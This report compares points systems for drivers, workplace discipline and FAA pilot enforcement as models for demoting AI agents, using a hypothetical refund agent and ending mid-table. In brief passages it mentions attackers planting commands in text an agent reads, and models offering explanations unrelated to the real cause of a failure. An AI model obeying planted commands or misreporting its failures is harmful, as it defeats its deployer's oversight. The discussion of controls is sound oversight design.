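# Graduated sanctions for drivers, workers and pilots as models for demoting AI agents

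## What graduated sanctions do and what it means to demote an AI agent

A graduated sanction is a penalty that becomes more severe with the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record. Most systems that license or employ people for risky work use some version of this. Drivers collect penalty points that can lead to losing their licence, employees usually get a warning before dismissal, and regulators can suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate. A sanction ladder is a series of such responses, each more severe than the one before.

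Organisations that run AI agents have begun to develop graduated sanctions for them. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools, often with no person approving each action. After a failure, the organisation can reduce what the agent may do alone, and restore it later. Graduated sanctions for people are an obvious model, but how well they would work for AI agents depends heavily on why they work for people. A driver who is one offence away from a ban has a reason to slow down because she wants to keep driving, and software may have no comparable motive.

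The best-known general statement of the idea comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how fishers, irrigators and forest users govern the resources they share. In 1990 she published eight design principles that she had found in the arrangements that lasted, some of them for centuries. The fifth is graduated sanctions, under which other users, or officials who answer to them, tend to give rule-breakers penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom wrote that this finding had puzzled her. She knew the economics of crime from 15 years of research on policing. That theory holds that a penalty must be large enough to make the offence unprofitable on average, even when the chance of getting caught is low. In many of the systems she studied, the first penalty was so small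 that illegal harvesting was still profitable.

Ostrom thought the first penalty works mainly by giving people information. Someone who broke a rule by mistake, or in a bad year, learns that others noticed but still trust them. Everyone else learns that breaches get noticed, which matters when people keep the rules only as long as they think others do. Ostrom also reported a review by Michael Cox of 33 studies that had tested her principles. Twenty-four supported them moderately or strongly, and five found against them. Those figures reflect each study's overall findings on the principles, so they are weak evidence for the fifth principle, graduated sanctions, on its own.

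### Four functions

The European Transport Safety Council's fact sheet *Combatting Speed through Penalty Point Systems* (2008) divides the effect of penalty points for drivers into deterrence, selection and correction. *The BestPoint Handbook* (Van Schagen and Machata, 2012), a guide for European licensing authorities, uses the same division under slightly different names. "Selection" covers both finding repeat offenders and taking them off the road. An organisation can find them without removing them, so it is better to treat these as separate functions, which makes four in total.

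Deterrence is a change in behaviour caused by the prospect of a sanction. ETSC describes it simply as fear. It depends on drivers knowing that the system exists and believing that the police might catch them, which is why van Schagen and Machata call publicity and enforcement indispensable.

Restriction, which criminologists call incapacitation, prevents harm by removing the means to cause it, whatever the sanctioned party wants. With people, it is often incomplete. Van Schagen and Machata cite an estimate that up to 30% of drivers sentenced for alcohol violations keep driving after they lose their licence. Banned drivers may still have access to a car, so much of a ban's restrictive effect comes from deterrence, through the penalty for driving unlicensed.

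Correction changes the person or system to make the failure less likely. For drivers, this usually means taking a course or retaking the driving test.

The fourth function of graduated sanctions is to keep a record. Points on a licence would be useful to an insurer or an employer even if they carried no threat of punishment. Sagberg and Ingebrigtsen's *Effects of a penalty point system on traffic violations* separates this function from deterrence, using three years of national register data on Norwegian car drivers. In Norway, eight points within three years bring a six-month disqualification, and a typical offence costs a fully licensed driver two or three. Among drivers with up to four points in one year, those with more points picked up more the next year, which shows that past offences predict new ones. Beyond four points, the number picked up the next year fell. Sagberg and Ingebrigtsen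 attribute this fall to deterrence, since those drivers could lose their licence at the next offence.

A record predicts future conduct better when it captures more of past conduct. *Het effect van puntenstelsels op de verkeersveiligheid*, a literature review from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, concludes that points systems identify many accident-prone drivers too late, partly because most offences go unpunished. Dutch police stopped the driver in only 12.8% of registered offences, and without a stop, they have no one to give points to. Software can capture much more, because it can log every action an AI agent takes. But a log of 1,000 refunds does not show which ones were wrong, so someone still has to check them.

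### Authority and demotion

An agent's authority is the set of actions it may take without a person's approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes two parts of this authority. The first is the tools the agent can use and its permissions on them, such as whether it may only read a customer database or also change it. The second is human involvement. The deployer, the organisation that runs the agent and decides what it may do, can require approval for every step or only for critical ones, such as payments above a set amount. Spending limits involve both parts, since they set the amount above which the agent needs approval.

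Suppose an online retailer runs an agent that handles 1,000 refund requests a day, and has defined four levels of authority for it.

| Level | What the agent may do without a person's approval | Most it can pay out alone in a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Draft refunds only | $0 |
| 2 | Pay refunds of up to $50 | $50,000 |
| 3 | Pay refunds of up to $500 | $500,000 |
| 4 | Pay refunds of up to $5,000 | $5,000,000 |

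The last column is calculated as if every request led to one payment at the limit. Real losses would be far smaller, but the limit guarantees only the maximum, which falls by a factor of ten with each step down from level 4 to level 2. The zero at level 1 is a little too low, because a person who has to approve 1,000 drafts a day may stop reading them.

A demotion is a cut in an agent's authority made because of its conduct or failures. If the retailer moves its agent from level 3 to level 2, the model itself stays the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The essay also separates autonomy from the range of tools an agent can use. An agent that runs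 all day unsupervised has a lot of autonomy even if its only tool is a calculator. So the retailer could demote its agent either by removing the payment tool or by requiring more approvals.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, made a control of this kind generally available in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security and compliance teams can use it to define tool access without modifying the agent's code. A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each request, and a policy engine checks the request against written rules. The engine refuses anything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that allows it. The sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is a refund cap. The stated requirement is "$500 or less", but the rule mistakenly allows only amounts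 below $500, so the engine, which enforces rules as written, would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

A cap on single payments does not help much if the agent can pay the same customer ten times. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that use earlier events to require a prior approval, block an action after a set number of uses, or keep a running total under a budget. These rules consider only events in the current session, so they would miss a customer who comes back the next day.

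AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the standard argument for putting the limit outside the model, rather than having the retailer instruct the agent to stay under $50. A language model's decisions cannot be guaranteed in advance, and an attacker can plant commands in the text it reads. The model may therefore fail to follow an instruction in its prompt, but a check at the gateway still applies when that happens. AWS has a product to sell, but the argument seems right. The main limitation is that the check covers only requests that pass through the gateway. Some agents operate an ordinary computer and browser and, as IMDA points out, can do anything a person could do at the same screen, so capping one payment tool restrains them much less.

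When an agent in the AWS design requests its list of tools, the gateway leaves out any action that the current rules forbid in every case. Driver licensing has no counterpart to this. If the retailer's rules at level 1 forbid all payments, the payment tool disappears from the agent's list. The demotion takes full effect even though the model hasn't been told about it.

### The transfer test

This suggests testing each feature of the human systems by asking whether its justification still holds when the sanctioned party has no fears or desires. If it does, the feature transfers to AI agents.

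Deterrence fails the test by definition. Whether agents ever respond to the prospect of demotion is still a question for experiments, but a deployer doesn't need to wait for the answer to rely on whatever passes the test.

Restriction works on AI agents, and works better than it does on drivers. At level 2 the gateway blocks a $200 refund whether the agent misread the returns policy, received a bad prompt or fell for a fraudster's message. A driver who loses their licence can still drive, but the agent can't issue the refund unless it has another route to the money.

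Correction is still an aim when demoting an AI agent, but someone has to make the repair as a separate step. A penalty can itself correct some of a person's behavior, since an employee who loses some responsibility may take more care afterwards. The refund agent at level 2 will probably make the same mistakes it made at level 3, though on smaller refunds, until somebody changes its instructions, its tools or the model.

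A record of failures is also useful for AI agents, because past failures can help predict future ones whether or not the agent has a motive. But this works only if the system with that record is still in use, and a deployer can replace the model behind an agent overnight.

The same test applies to whole theories of enforcement. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, describes a pyramid of responses for regulating businesses, in which each layer is meant for a different kind of actor. Dialogue at the base suits the virtuous, deterrence in the middle suits rational calculators, and incapacitation at the top suits the incompetent or irrational. The top layer best fits a failing AI agent. Braithwaite's example for that layer is a nuclear plant manager who lacks the engineering knowledge for the job and has to be moved out of it, however good his intentions.

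Braithwaite's reasons for starting at the base fit AI agents much less well. He argues that persuasion takes fewer resources than coercion, and that people comply more readily with coercion when the regulator has tried talking first, because they see it as legitimate. Neither reason carries over to an agent that the deployer can restrict by editing a rule. If the retailer should drop its agent one level instead of switching it off, there must be another reason, such as the value of the work lost or doubt about how much a single failure proves. Ostrom's small first penalty also loses part of its purpose, because reassurance about trust is wasted on the agent, but the deployer can still use the information the penalty provides.

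Sanctions can improve a group of agents through selection, which requires neither fear nor repair. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Ostrom's principles to firms that use AI agents. It treats the principles as mechanisms that change the payoffs in a game, and the agents as subject to selection for accuracy and profit. Payoffs only matter if something acts on them, and selection can do so. A retailer that runs several refund agents and keeps retiring the worst should end up with better ones on average, even if no individual agent changes.

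### Agent, deployer and developer

A sanction for a bad refund could also fall on an organisation, which does have things to lose. In the example, the retailer is the deployer and the developer is the organisation that trained the underlying model. There may also be a software vendor between them.

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says businesses are as responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if someone else designed it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. One of the CMA's examples is a refund agent that does not always apply the company's extended returns policy, so some customers may not get money they are owed. Moving such an agent from level 3 to level 2 would not help those customers, because the lower limit restricts payments and the problem is refused refunds. The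 company would also have to require approval for refusals.

Sanctions can also apply to an agent's builder. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body issue builders "autonomy certificates", which would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. A change to the model, the tools or the operating environment could invalidate the certificate. Lowering the certified level would affect every business that uses the agent, while the retailer's decision to demote the agent affects only the retailer.

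Even that demotion creates work for the deployer. If 200 of the 1,000 daily requests are for amounts between $50 and $500, moving the agent from level 3 to level 2 sends 200 decisions a day to staff, which takes ten hours at three minutes each. The extra work gives the retailer a good reason to get the agent repaired, but also a reason to avoid demoting it in the first place.

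## How licence points, workplace discipline and pilot certificate action work

The online retailer in the example has four levels of authority for its refund agent, but no rule for when to move the agent between them. Licensing authorities and employers have used such rules for decades. Driver licensing authorities mostly count offences. Employers judge each case within a set procedure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) looks first at why a pilot broke a rule and whether the pilot will help fix the problem.

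### Drivers

The British government's list of offences, *Penalty points (endorsements)*, sets the points for each offence on a scale from 1 to 11, although no offence on the list carries fewer than 2. Ignoring a red light or driving on a defective tyre carries 3 points. Speeding carries 3 to 6, driving without insurance 6 to 8, and failing to stop after an accident 5 to 10. The most serious offences, such as causing death by dangerous driving, can carry 11.

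A driver in Great Britain who collects 12 points within three years faces a ban. According to the government's guide *Driving disqualifications*, it can last six months the first time, 12 months for a second disqualification within three years and two years for a third. A single offence carries at most 11 points, so no one reaches the threshold through one offence. Courts can ban a driver for one serious offence, so the 12-point rule mainly applies to people who commit several lesser ones. After a ban of 56 days or more, the driver has to apply for a new licence, and the court may also require a new driving test.

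The British points system has no formal step between the first point and the twelfth. Northern Ireland has its own system with the same twelve-point threshold. Its government website, nidirect, describes the growing total as the warning, and drivers have to keep count themselves.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sends a driver two letters before it suspends her licence. Its points scale is coarser than Britain's. According to Shouse Law Group, a law firm, the DMV gives one point for an accident or a moving violation such as running a stop sign, and two for a criminal driving offence such as drunk driving. A driver gets a warning letter at two points in one year, four in two years or six in three. One more point within the same period brings a notice that the DMV intends to suspend her licence, and another brings the suspension, at four points in one year, six in two or eight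 in three.

Using several periods at once lets the DMV catch both a sudden run of offences and a steady habit. Eight points in three years averages only about 2.7 a year, a lower rate than four points in one year. But a driver who gets a one-point ticket slightly less often than every six months would still stay at the warning level indefinitely.

The first letter takes nothing away from the driver, so any effect it has depends on how the driver feels about it. A California DMV (2020) research report calls this letter low-threat and the second a more severe warning. *DMV*, a post by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, quotes an earlier version of the first letter, which the group initially took for a joke. That version told drivers that their records were much worse than the average Californian's, and that good, caring people can injure or kill through careless decisions.

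California's third step is a one-year probation that includes a six-month suspension, starting 34 days after the DMV mails the order. Another violation during probation, or a collision for which the driver was responsible, brings a further six-month suspension and extends the probation by a year. During a suspension, a collision counts even if someone else caused it, presumably because the driver should not have been driving. A third violation of probation leads to a one-year revocation.

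Germany also sends two letters before a driver loses the licence, but it uses a smaller points scale. According to *Driver Fitness Assessment System*, published by the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), an offence that impairs road safety carries one point. Offences that particularly impair it carry two, as do some crimes, and crimes that also lead to loss of the licence carry three. Since 2014, only fines of €60 or more have led to points, according to a leaflet from the district of Rheinisch-Bergischer Kreis.

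The licensing authority must act at fixed point totals. At 4 or 5 points it sends a first reprimand with information about the points system, according to City of Munich's *Traffic offences and misdemeanours*. At 6 or 7 it sends a warning, and at 8 it withdraws the licence. City of Erlangen's *Driving license; ordering measures in accordance with the driving fitness assessment system* lists a €17.90 fee that the driver pays for each letter. A driver with up to 5 points can remove one by attending a voluntary seminar, but only once every five years, according to BayernPortal, Bavaria's public services website. From 6 points, drivers can still attend, but this no longer removes a point. After losing the licence, the driver must wait at least six months for a new one and usually has to pass a medical and psychological assessment.

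Suppose an experienced driver commits a minor speeding offence every three months, gets caught each time, and always receives the lowest number of points for it. Ignoring the time that the paperwork takes, the three systems would respond like this:

| Offence | Great Britain | California | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, January | 3 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second, April | 6 points | 2 points: warning letter | 2 points |
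| Third, July | 9 points | 3 points: notice of intent to suspend | 3 points |
| Fourth, October | 12 points: six-month ban | 4 points: probation with six-month suspension | 4 points: reprimand |
| Sixth, April | | | 6 points: warning |
| Eighth, October | | | 8 points: loss of licence |

The driver loses her licence after nine months in Britain and California, and after 21 months in Germany. Taking the German seminar would delay this by three months. California sends her a letter before she loses her licence, but Britain does not. Germany makes it harder for her to return to driving afterwards.

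New drivers in Great Britain lose their licence if they reach 6 points within two years of passing their test, according to *Penalty points (endorsements)*. The driver in the example would lose hers at the second offence and have to retake both the theory and practical tests. Germany has separate graduated sanctions for new drivers, described in KBA's *Rund um den Punkt*. One serious offence or two lesser ones lead to a compulsory seminar and two more years of probation. If this happens again, the driver gets a warning, and the third time she loses her licence. One reason to be stricter with new drivers is that nobody knows much about their driving yet, and nobody knows much about how a newly deployed AI agent behaves either.

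In Germany, the authority must issue the reprimand and the warning before it can withdraw a licence, but the driver does not necessarily get time to react to each step before the next. If a driver reaches 8 points before the authority has sent the warning, the authority sends it then and the law reduces the total to 7. The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2017) upheld the withdrawal of a man's licence although his last offence had apparently come before the warning. He had also received a warning in 2011 under the previous points system, and had 12 points under that system when the 2014 reform converted them to 5.

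That decision makes sense if the points measure how dangerous a driver is, but much less sense if the warning is meant to change his behaviour, since he could not respond to a letter he had not yet received. For an AI agent, the first reading is the useful one, because a failure discovered late is still evidence about the agent, whatever warnings the deployer had sent by then.

A points system also depends on giving the points to the right person. A speed camera photographs a car, and the car's owner may be able to find someone else who will claim to have been driving. Autohaus' *StVG-Novelle ab Juli* reported heavy penalties for trading points in Germany from July 2026. In October, n-tv's *Urteil* (2026) covered a Federal Constitutional Court case on the same practice and reported that drivers who try to pass their points to someone uninvolved can expect a fine. A deployer whose agents share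 one account has a related problem, even without dishonesty, because its log may not show which agent made a payment.

Even when nobody disputes who was driving, the process can take years. In a Bavarian judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2024), the KBA had reported in December 2017 that a driver had four points. He eventually lost his licence and sued unsuccessfully to get it back.

### Workers

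Employers rarely set a fixed penalty for each offence. Suppose the retailer also employs a clerk to handle refunds, and he keeps approving claims that the returns policy rules out. Under a typical American policy of progressive discipline, his supervisor first warns him orally and makes a note of it. If he does it again, he gets a written warning that describes the problem, the change required and what will happen if he doesn't make it. The third step is often a few days' suspension without pay or a demotion to work that does not involve approving payments, and the last is dismissal.

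For the clerk, demotion works as both deterrence and restriction, while a deployer can count only on the restriction.

Graduated workplace discipline came out of union bargaining in the United States in the 1930s. Until then, employers could normally fire workers at any time for almost any reason, and in many factories the foreman decided whom to fire. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 and the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protected collective bargaining, and unions used it to win contracts that allowed dismissal only for "just cause". Disputed dismissals went to an arbitrator. Arbitrators generally thought discipline should correct the worker if possible, so an employer who had not tried a milder penalty first was likely to lose unless the offence was grave.

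In the 1966 *Enterprise Wire* case, the arbitrator Carroll Daugherty set out seven questions for deciding whether an employer had just cause to discipline a worker. Did the employer warn the worker of the consequences? Was the rule reasonable? Did the employer investigate before imposing the penalty, was the investigation fair, and did it produce substantial evidence? Had the employer treated other workers the same way? Did the penalty fit the offence and the worker's record? The warning matters because a person can act on it. The questions about investigation and evidence protect against punishing someone for something that did not happen or that someone else did. A retailer that wrongly cuts an AI agent's authority pays for the lost work, so it has its own reason to want the same protection.

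Most American workers have no union contract. Outside Montana, a private employer can usually dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not an illegal one such as race. Company policy sets the disciplinary steps for these workers, and many handbooks say the company may skip steps.

Federal employees have more protection because Congress wrote parts of their disciplinary ladder into law. An agency that wants to suspend someone for up to 14 days must give written notice and a chance to answer. For a longer suspension, a demotion or removal, it must normally give at least 30 days' notice. It can shorten the notice period if it has reasonable cause to believe the employee committed a crime punishable by imprisonment. Under a separate procedure for poor performance, the agency must first give the employee a chance to show acceptable work.

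In misconduct procedures, employers assume that the worker could have followed the rule but chose not to or did not bother, whereas in performance procedures they judge only whether the work is good enough. An AI agent that misreads a returns policy looks much more like a case of poor performance, so the deployer can leave blame aside.

In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management issued a rule that lets the president move career federal posts that influence policy into a category without these procedural protections. The office estimated that the rule could affect about 50,000 posts.

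In Britain the main text is the *Code of Practice on Disciplinary and Grievance Procedures* (2015) from Acas, the public body that helps settle workplace disputes. Under the code, the retailer would establish the facts and tell the clerk in writing what the problem is. It would then hold a meeting, to which he could bring a companion, before deciding on any penalty. He could appeal the decision. Where practicable, one person should investigate a misconduct case and another run the hearing.

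The usual penalties are a written warning, then a final written warning for further misconduct or failure to improve within a set period, and then dismissal. The code also allows demotion or loss of seniority as the last step, if the clerk's contract provides for it. An oral warning belongs to the informal stage, which Acas encourages employers to try first.

If a first offence is serious, the employer can skip the milder penalties and give the clerk a final written warning. Gross misconduct can lead to dismissal without notice, even for a first offence. The code's examples include theft, fraud, physical violence and gross negligence. In either case, the employer still has to investigate and follow a fair procedure.

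While the retailer investigates a suspected fraud, it may suspend the clerk on full pay. Under the code, the suspension should be as brief as possible, and the employer should make clear that it is not a disciplinary action. Similarly, a deployer can switch off an agent's payment tool within minutes of a suspicious refund, on very little evidence, if it treats this as a precaution and reviews it soon, but it needs a better reason for a lasting demotion.

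Employment tribunals take the code into account, although it is not itself law. They can raise compensation by up to 25% if the employer unreasonably ignored the code, or lower it if the employee did. Since a 1978 case involving British Home Stores, tribunals deciding whether a dismissal for misconduct was fair have asked whether the employer honestly believed the clerk was guilty, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation, rather than whether he was in fact guilty.

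British employees currently need, in general, two years' service before they can claim unfair dismissal. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts this to six months from 1 January 2027. Until an employee reaches the qualifying period, the employer can usually skip the graduated disciplinary steps with little legal risk. This is harsh, but it resembles the lower points limit for new drivers.

### Pilots

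In the United States, a pilot's licence is called a certificate. Until 2015 the FAA relied much more on punishing pilots who broke its rules. In June of that year, the *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Philosophy* (2015) set out a different approach, which the agency renamed the Compliance Program in 2018. According to Kent Jackson, an aviation lawyer writing in Aviation Week's *Point Of Law*, the FAA wanted to find the causes of incidents and had come to believe that enforcement sometimes stopped people from talking openly about what went wrong.

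The FAA's current *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Program* (Order 8000.373C, 2022) recognises that some breaches come from flawed procedures, simple mistakes, lack of understanding or diminished skills. It says the best response to these is to find the root cause and fix it through training or better procedures. In Aviation Week's *Checklist*, the FAA explains that a pilot deviation that might once have required enforcement may now lead to training, education or counselling.

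The FAA (2018) issued Order 2150.3C to replace an order from 2007 and has since amended it 13 times. Chapter 5, which the FAA revised in November 2022 (FAA, 2022), gives staff three options: compliance action, administrative action and legal enforcement action. The current consolidated order keeps the same three.

Suppose a private pilot misreads a chart and flies into controlled airspace without permission. An FAA inspector first checks whether the case requires legal enforcement. The inspector must refer it to the agency's lawyers if the pilot acted intentionally, knowing that the entry was prohibited, or recklessly, with gross disregard for safety. Referral is also required if her conduct created an unacceptable risk that milder action would not address, or if a statute requires enforcement. Unless the law requires enforcement, an exception is possible if a senior official explains in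 writing why legal action would serve no useful purpose.

She made an honest mistake, so the inspector asks whether she is "willing and able" to comply. She can show she is willing by accepting responsibility, sharing information about what happened and promptly agreeing to a correction. She is able if she has the time, money and equipment for the correction, and has or can acquire the required knowledge and skill. If she meets both conditions, the inspector may choose compliance action, such as some hours of navigation training with a flight instructor. The FAA teaches flight instructors about their part in this remedial training.

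"Willing" is a poor condition to apply to an AI agent, because language models readily apologise and explain themselves when asked, and the explanation may have little to do with the cause. It makes more sense to ask whether the deployer or the software vendor is willing to disclose and repair the failure. "Able" is easier to apply, since someone needs the access, data and skill to make the repair.

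The inspector must document the breach, its cause, the corrective action and whether the pilot completed it. Compliance action is not a punishment or a finding that she violated a rule, but it stays on record, and the FAA will consider it if she breaks a rule again. The FAA can also make recommendations when it has a safety concern but no evidence of a violation, and it cannot punish her for ignoring them.

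If the correction fails, the next step depends on why. If the pilot agrees to the training and never takes it, the inspector must recommend legal enforcement for the original breach. If she completes it and makes the same mistake again, the FAA may try a different correction. This seems to me the most useful rule in the order for AI agents. It distinguishes a repair that nobody made, which is a reason to put pressure on the organisation responsible, from one that did not work, which suggests that somebody got the cause wrong.

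The FAA uses administrative action when it decides that compliance action will not be enough but the case does not call for legal enforcement. It can send a warning notice, which sets out the facts and asks the pilot to comply in future, or a letter of correction, which also records a correction and a deadline. Neither restricts the pilot's flying. If the pilot fails to complete the agreed correction, the case goes to the FAA's lawyers.

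The FAA has no equivalent of the 12-point threshold for repeated breaches. Its staff should consider a "progressive response", but they can use any of the three routes, taking account of the safety risk. They count it as repetition when someone breaks the same or a similar rule again, or breaks several different rules because of one common cause. On that approach, a refund agent that overpays some customers and wrongly refuses others because of the same outdated policy document has one repeated problem. A points system would score each error separately and might never connect them.

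Legal enforcement can lead to a fine (civil penalty) or to suspension or revocation of the certificate. A suspension for a fixed number of days is mainly a punishment, and the pilot gets the certificate back at the end whether or not her flying has improved. Revocation is for someone who is not qualified to hold the certificate, and she normally has to wait a year before applying for a new one. The FAA generally has six months from the breach to begin a punitive action against a pilot's certificate and two years to begin most civil penalty cases, so an inspector who tries training first has to keep track of the deadline.

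Under the order, a pilot can be "not qualified" because her skills are weak or because she lacks the care, judgment and responsibility that the certificate requires. The FAA can address weak skills through compliance or administrative action, as long as she meets the standard whenever she flies. It must send the second kind of case to the lawyers. It must also send them every case of deliberately falsified records, because its other safety decisions depend on accurate data.

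Whichever route it takes, the FAA can re-examine a pilot if it questions her competence. An inspector tests her on the relevant skills. If she fails or refuses, the FAA can suspend her certificate until she passes, or revoke it. Unlike the fixed suspension, this restriction ends when there is new evidence of her competence. It also works even if she doesn't fear it, so it easily passes the transfer test. A deployer could hold its refund agent at level 2 until the agent passes a test on the type of request it got wrong.

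Immediate dangers are handled separately from these procedures. If an inspector learns that a crew member may be about to fly drunk, the priority is to keep that person from flying, and sanctions are considered later. The inspector alerts the airline's management and the police. If the suspect tries to leave, the inspector does not physically detain them, but at an airport with a control tower can ask air traffic control to refuse the aircraft permission to take off. British employers make the same separation when they suspend someone on pay while they investigate.

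The lenient approach came under political pressure in 2025. After a private jet and a Southwest Airlines plane nearly collided in Chicago, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that pilots who disobey air traffic controllers should lose their licences. Jackson argued in Aviation Week that harsh enforcement would not improve safety and would require more inspectors and lawyers. He added that Order 8000.373C is internal guidance without the force of law, so the FAA could change it without the full procedure for making regulations.

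The FAA has so far kept the programme for pilots of crewed aircraft and become stricter with drones. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Implements Special Emphasis Enforcement Program for UAS Operations* (2026) gives 21 January 2026 as the date of Change 13, the latest amendment to Order 2150.3C. According to *Flying* magazine, the amendment requires legal enforcement against drone pilots who endanger the public, violate airspace restrictions, use a drone in another crime or show a lack of care, judgment or responsibility. They face fines of up to $75,000 and can lose all their pilot certificates, sometimes for a single event. NATA's *FAA Updates Enforcement Policy, Focusing on Non-Compliant UAS Operations* (2026), a trade association notice, nonetheless describes the amendment as reaffirming the wider Compliance and Enforcement Program.

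### The three ladders side by side

The steps are similar in all three systems, but a driver's position depends mostly on adding up points, while a worker's or a pilot's depends on someone's judgment of the case. A points total takes less work to apply and is harder to make exceptions to. But it doesn't show the cause of the failure, which a deployer needs to know before it can repair an agent.

| | Drivers | Workers | Pilots |
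| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First response | Points on the record | Oral or written warning | Training or counselling |
| Middle steps | Letters at set totals in California and Germany, none in Great Britain | Final written warning, suspension or demotion | Warning notice or letter of correction |
| Last steps | Ban or loss of licence | Dismissal | Civil penalty, suspension or revocation |
| Basis for the next step | Total points, usually within a set period | Employer's finding of further misconduct or no improvement | Cause, cooperation, safety risk and repetition |
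| Grounds for skipping steps | Serious driving crimes | Gross misconduct, such as theft or violence | Intentional or reckless conduct, or unacceptable risk |
| Way back | End of the ban, often a new application and sometimes a test | Usually a job elsewhere | End of the suspension, a passed re-examination or a new certificate |

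## How well the human systems work, and why

Points systems for drivers reduce crashes, at least for a while, and the best evidence suggests they do so mainly through deterrence. Suspending a licence also reduces crashes, partly because suspended drivers drive less. There is very little good evidence on workplace discipline or the enforcement of rules for pilots.

### Points systems across countries

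Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño (2012), in *Driving licenses based on points systems*, pooled the results of 26 studies from 11 countries. They estimated that introducing a points system cut crashes, deaths and injuries by 15 to 20%, and violations and risky driving by around 30%. But the effects lasted only about 16 months on average, which they attributed to a lack of enforcement. On this account, drivers take care at first because they expect the police to catch them, and relax when they rarely get caught. In one of the pooled studies, Mehmood (2010) found no significant effect on speeding in Al Ain, in the United Arab Emirates, and attributed this to the lack of effective traffic monitoring there.

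The 16-month figure is less reliable than it looks. Two of the Spanish studies behind it, by Pulido and colleagues (2010) and Novoa and colleagues (2010), are counted as showing an effect that lasted 18 months. But Spain introduced points in July 2006 and both studies used data only up to the end of 2007, so they couldn't have found a longer effect. A third Spanish study, by Aparicio Izquierdo and colleagues (2011), found that the effect persisted in 2009. Elsewhere the effect does seem to have faded quickly. In the Czech Republic, deaths fell by about 30%, but only for three months.

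Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Two statistical tests did not detect this bias, but plots of the results were lopsided, as they would be if such studies were missing.

Alonso, Faus, Esteban and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Point-based License Systems on Road Safety*, report about 21% fewer negative outcomes overall, 10% fewer deaths and 9% fewer non-fatal injuries. Seven of the ten studies they pooled were already in the 2012 analysis, so this is not independent confirmation. Their overall figure also mixes deaths with much milder outcomes, such as not wearing a seat belt.

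The newer analysis weighted studies by sample size, which gave almost half the weight to one Brazilian study by De Figueiredo and colleagues (2001). That study compared accidents and injuries before and after a new traffic code that introduced points and also raised fines. The older analysis, by Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño, deliberately left out simple before-and-after comparisons. It also gave more weight to precise estimates than to large samples, and kept crashes, driver behaviour and hospital admissions separate. It is therefore probably the better guide to the size of the effect, although neither analysis is strong evidence about how long the effect lasts.

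A before-and-after comparison can only isolate the effect of points if nothing else changed at the same time. In Spain, the government also ran a large publicity campaign in the first half of 2006 and wrote to about 14 million drivers. In December 2007 it made some serious traffic offences crimes, and in 2008 the economy went into recession, which usually means less driving. Researchers can adjust for an earlier trend or for unemployment, but not easily for another policy introduced in the same months.

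Rebollo-Sanz, Rodríguez-López and Rodríguez-Planas (2018), in *Penalty-Point System, Deterrence and Road Safety*, dealt with this by looking for a sudden drop on 1 July 2006, the day the Spanish points system began. They used police records of accidents outside towns, by province and day, for the two years before and after that date. Recessions and changes in the age of cars should show up as gradual trends, so a sudden drop is more likely to come from the points. The fines for these offences did not change.

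The published version, *Penalty-point system, deterrence and road safety* (2021), estimates that offenders, accidents and deaths each fell by 14% and injuries by 16%. These effects persisted, and the deterrent effect grew over time. Two checks in the 2018 version make the result more convincing. No similar drop appeared at a made-up start date in 2008, and accidents that points could not have prevented, such as those caused by sudden illness or a breakdown, did not clearly fall in 2006. The main remaining doubt is about the publicity campaign, which peaked just before the system started.

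Martínez-Gabaldón, Méndez Martínez and Martínez-Pérez (2019), in *Estimating the Impact of the Penalty Point System on Road Fatalities*, compared Spain with a "synthetic Spain" instead. This was a weighted average of European countries without points systems, mostly Belgium, chosen so that its death rate closely followed Spain's before 2006. In 2007 Spain's actual death rate was almost 15% below the synthetic one. By 2010 it was 5.3 per 100,000 people against a predicted 7.5, a reduction of 29%. (The headline figure of 40% seems to come from dividing the gap by the actual rate instead of the predicted one.)

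The 2007 result is easier to credit to the points system than the later ones. Martínez-Gabaldón and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the points from that of the publicity or the change in criminal law. Spain's recession was also much deeper than Belgium's. Still, two quite different methods both give a first-year fall in deaths of about 15%, and neither supports the view that the effect was gone after 18 months.

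Restriction can explain very little of this drop. Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues report that authorities had suspended less than 1% of licences, and adjusting for suspensions barely changed their estimates. Correction through courses can't explain a drop on the first day either, since no driver had yet lost a point. The drop was also larger for more serious offences, as we would expect if drivers were responding to the penalty. The number of offenders who would lose four points fell by 12%, while the number who would lose eight fell by 29%.

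Italy is an even clearer case. Benedettini and Nicita (2009), another study in the 2012 pool, found that driving improved before the Italian points system came into force, so drivers must have been reacting to news of it.

### Letters and suspensions in California

For years, California's DMV randomly chose some drivers who qualified for a letter or a hearing and gave them neither. Its data can therefore show what each step in a ladder of sanctions contributes, which national studies can't. *Negligent-Operator Treatment Evaluation System Program Effectiveness Report #7* (Marsh and Healey, 1995) compared treated and untreated drivers among 338,743 who entered the programme between 1991 and 1994.

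| Step | Change in crashes | Change in traffic citations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First warning letter | −4.4% | −5.3% |
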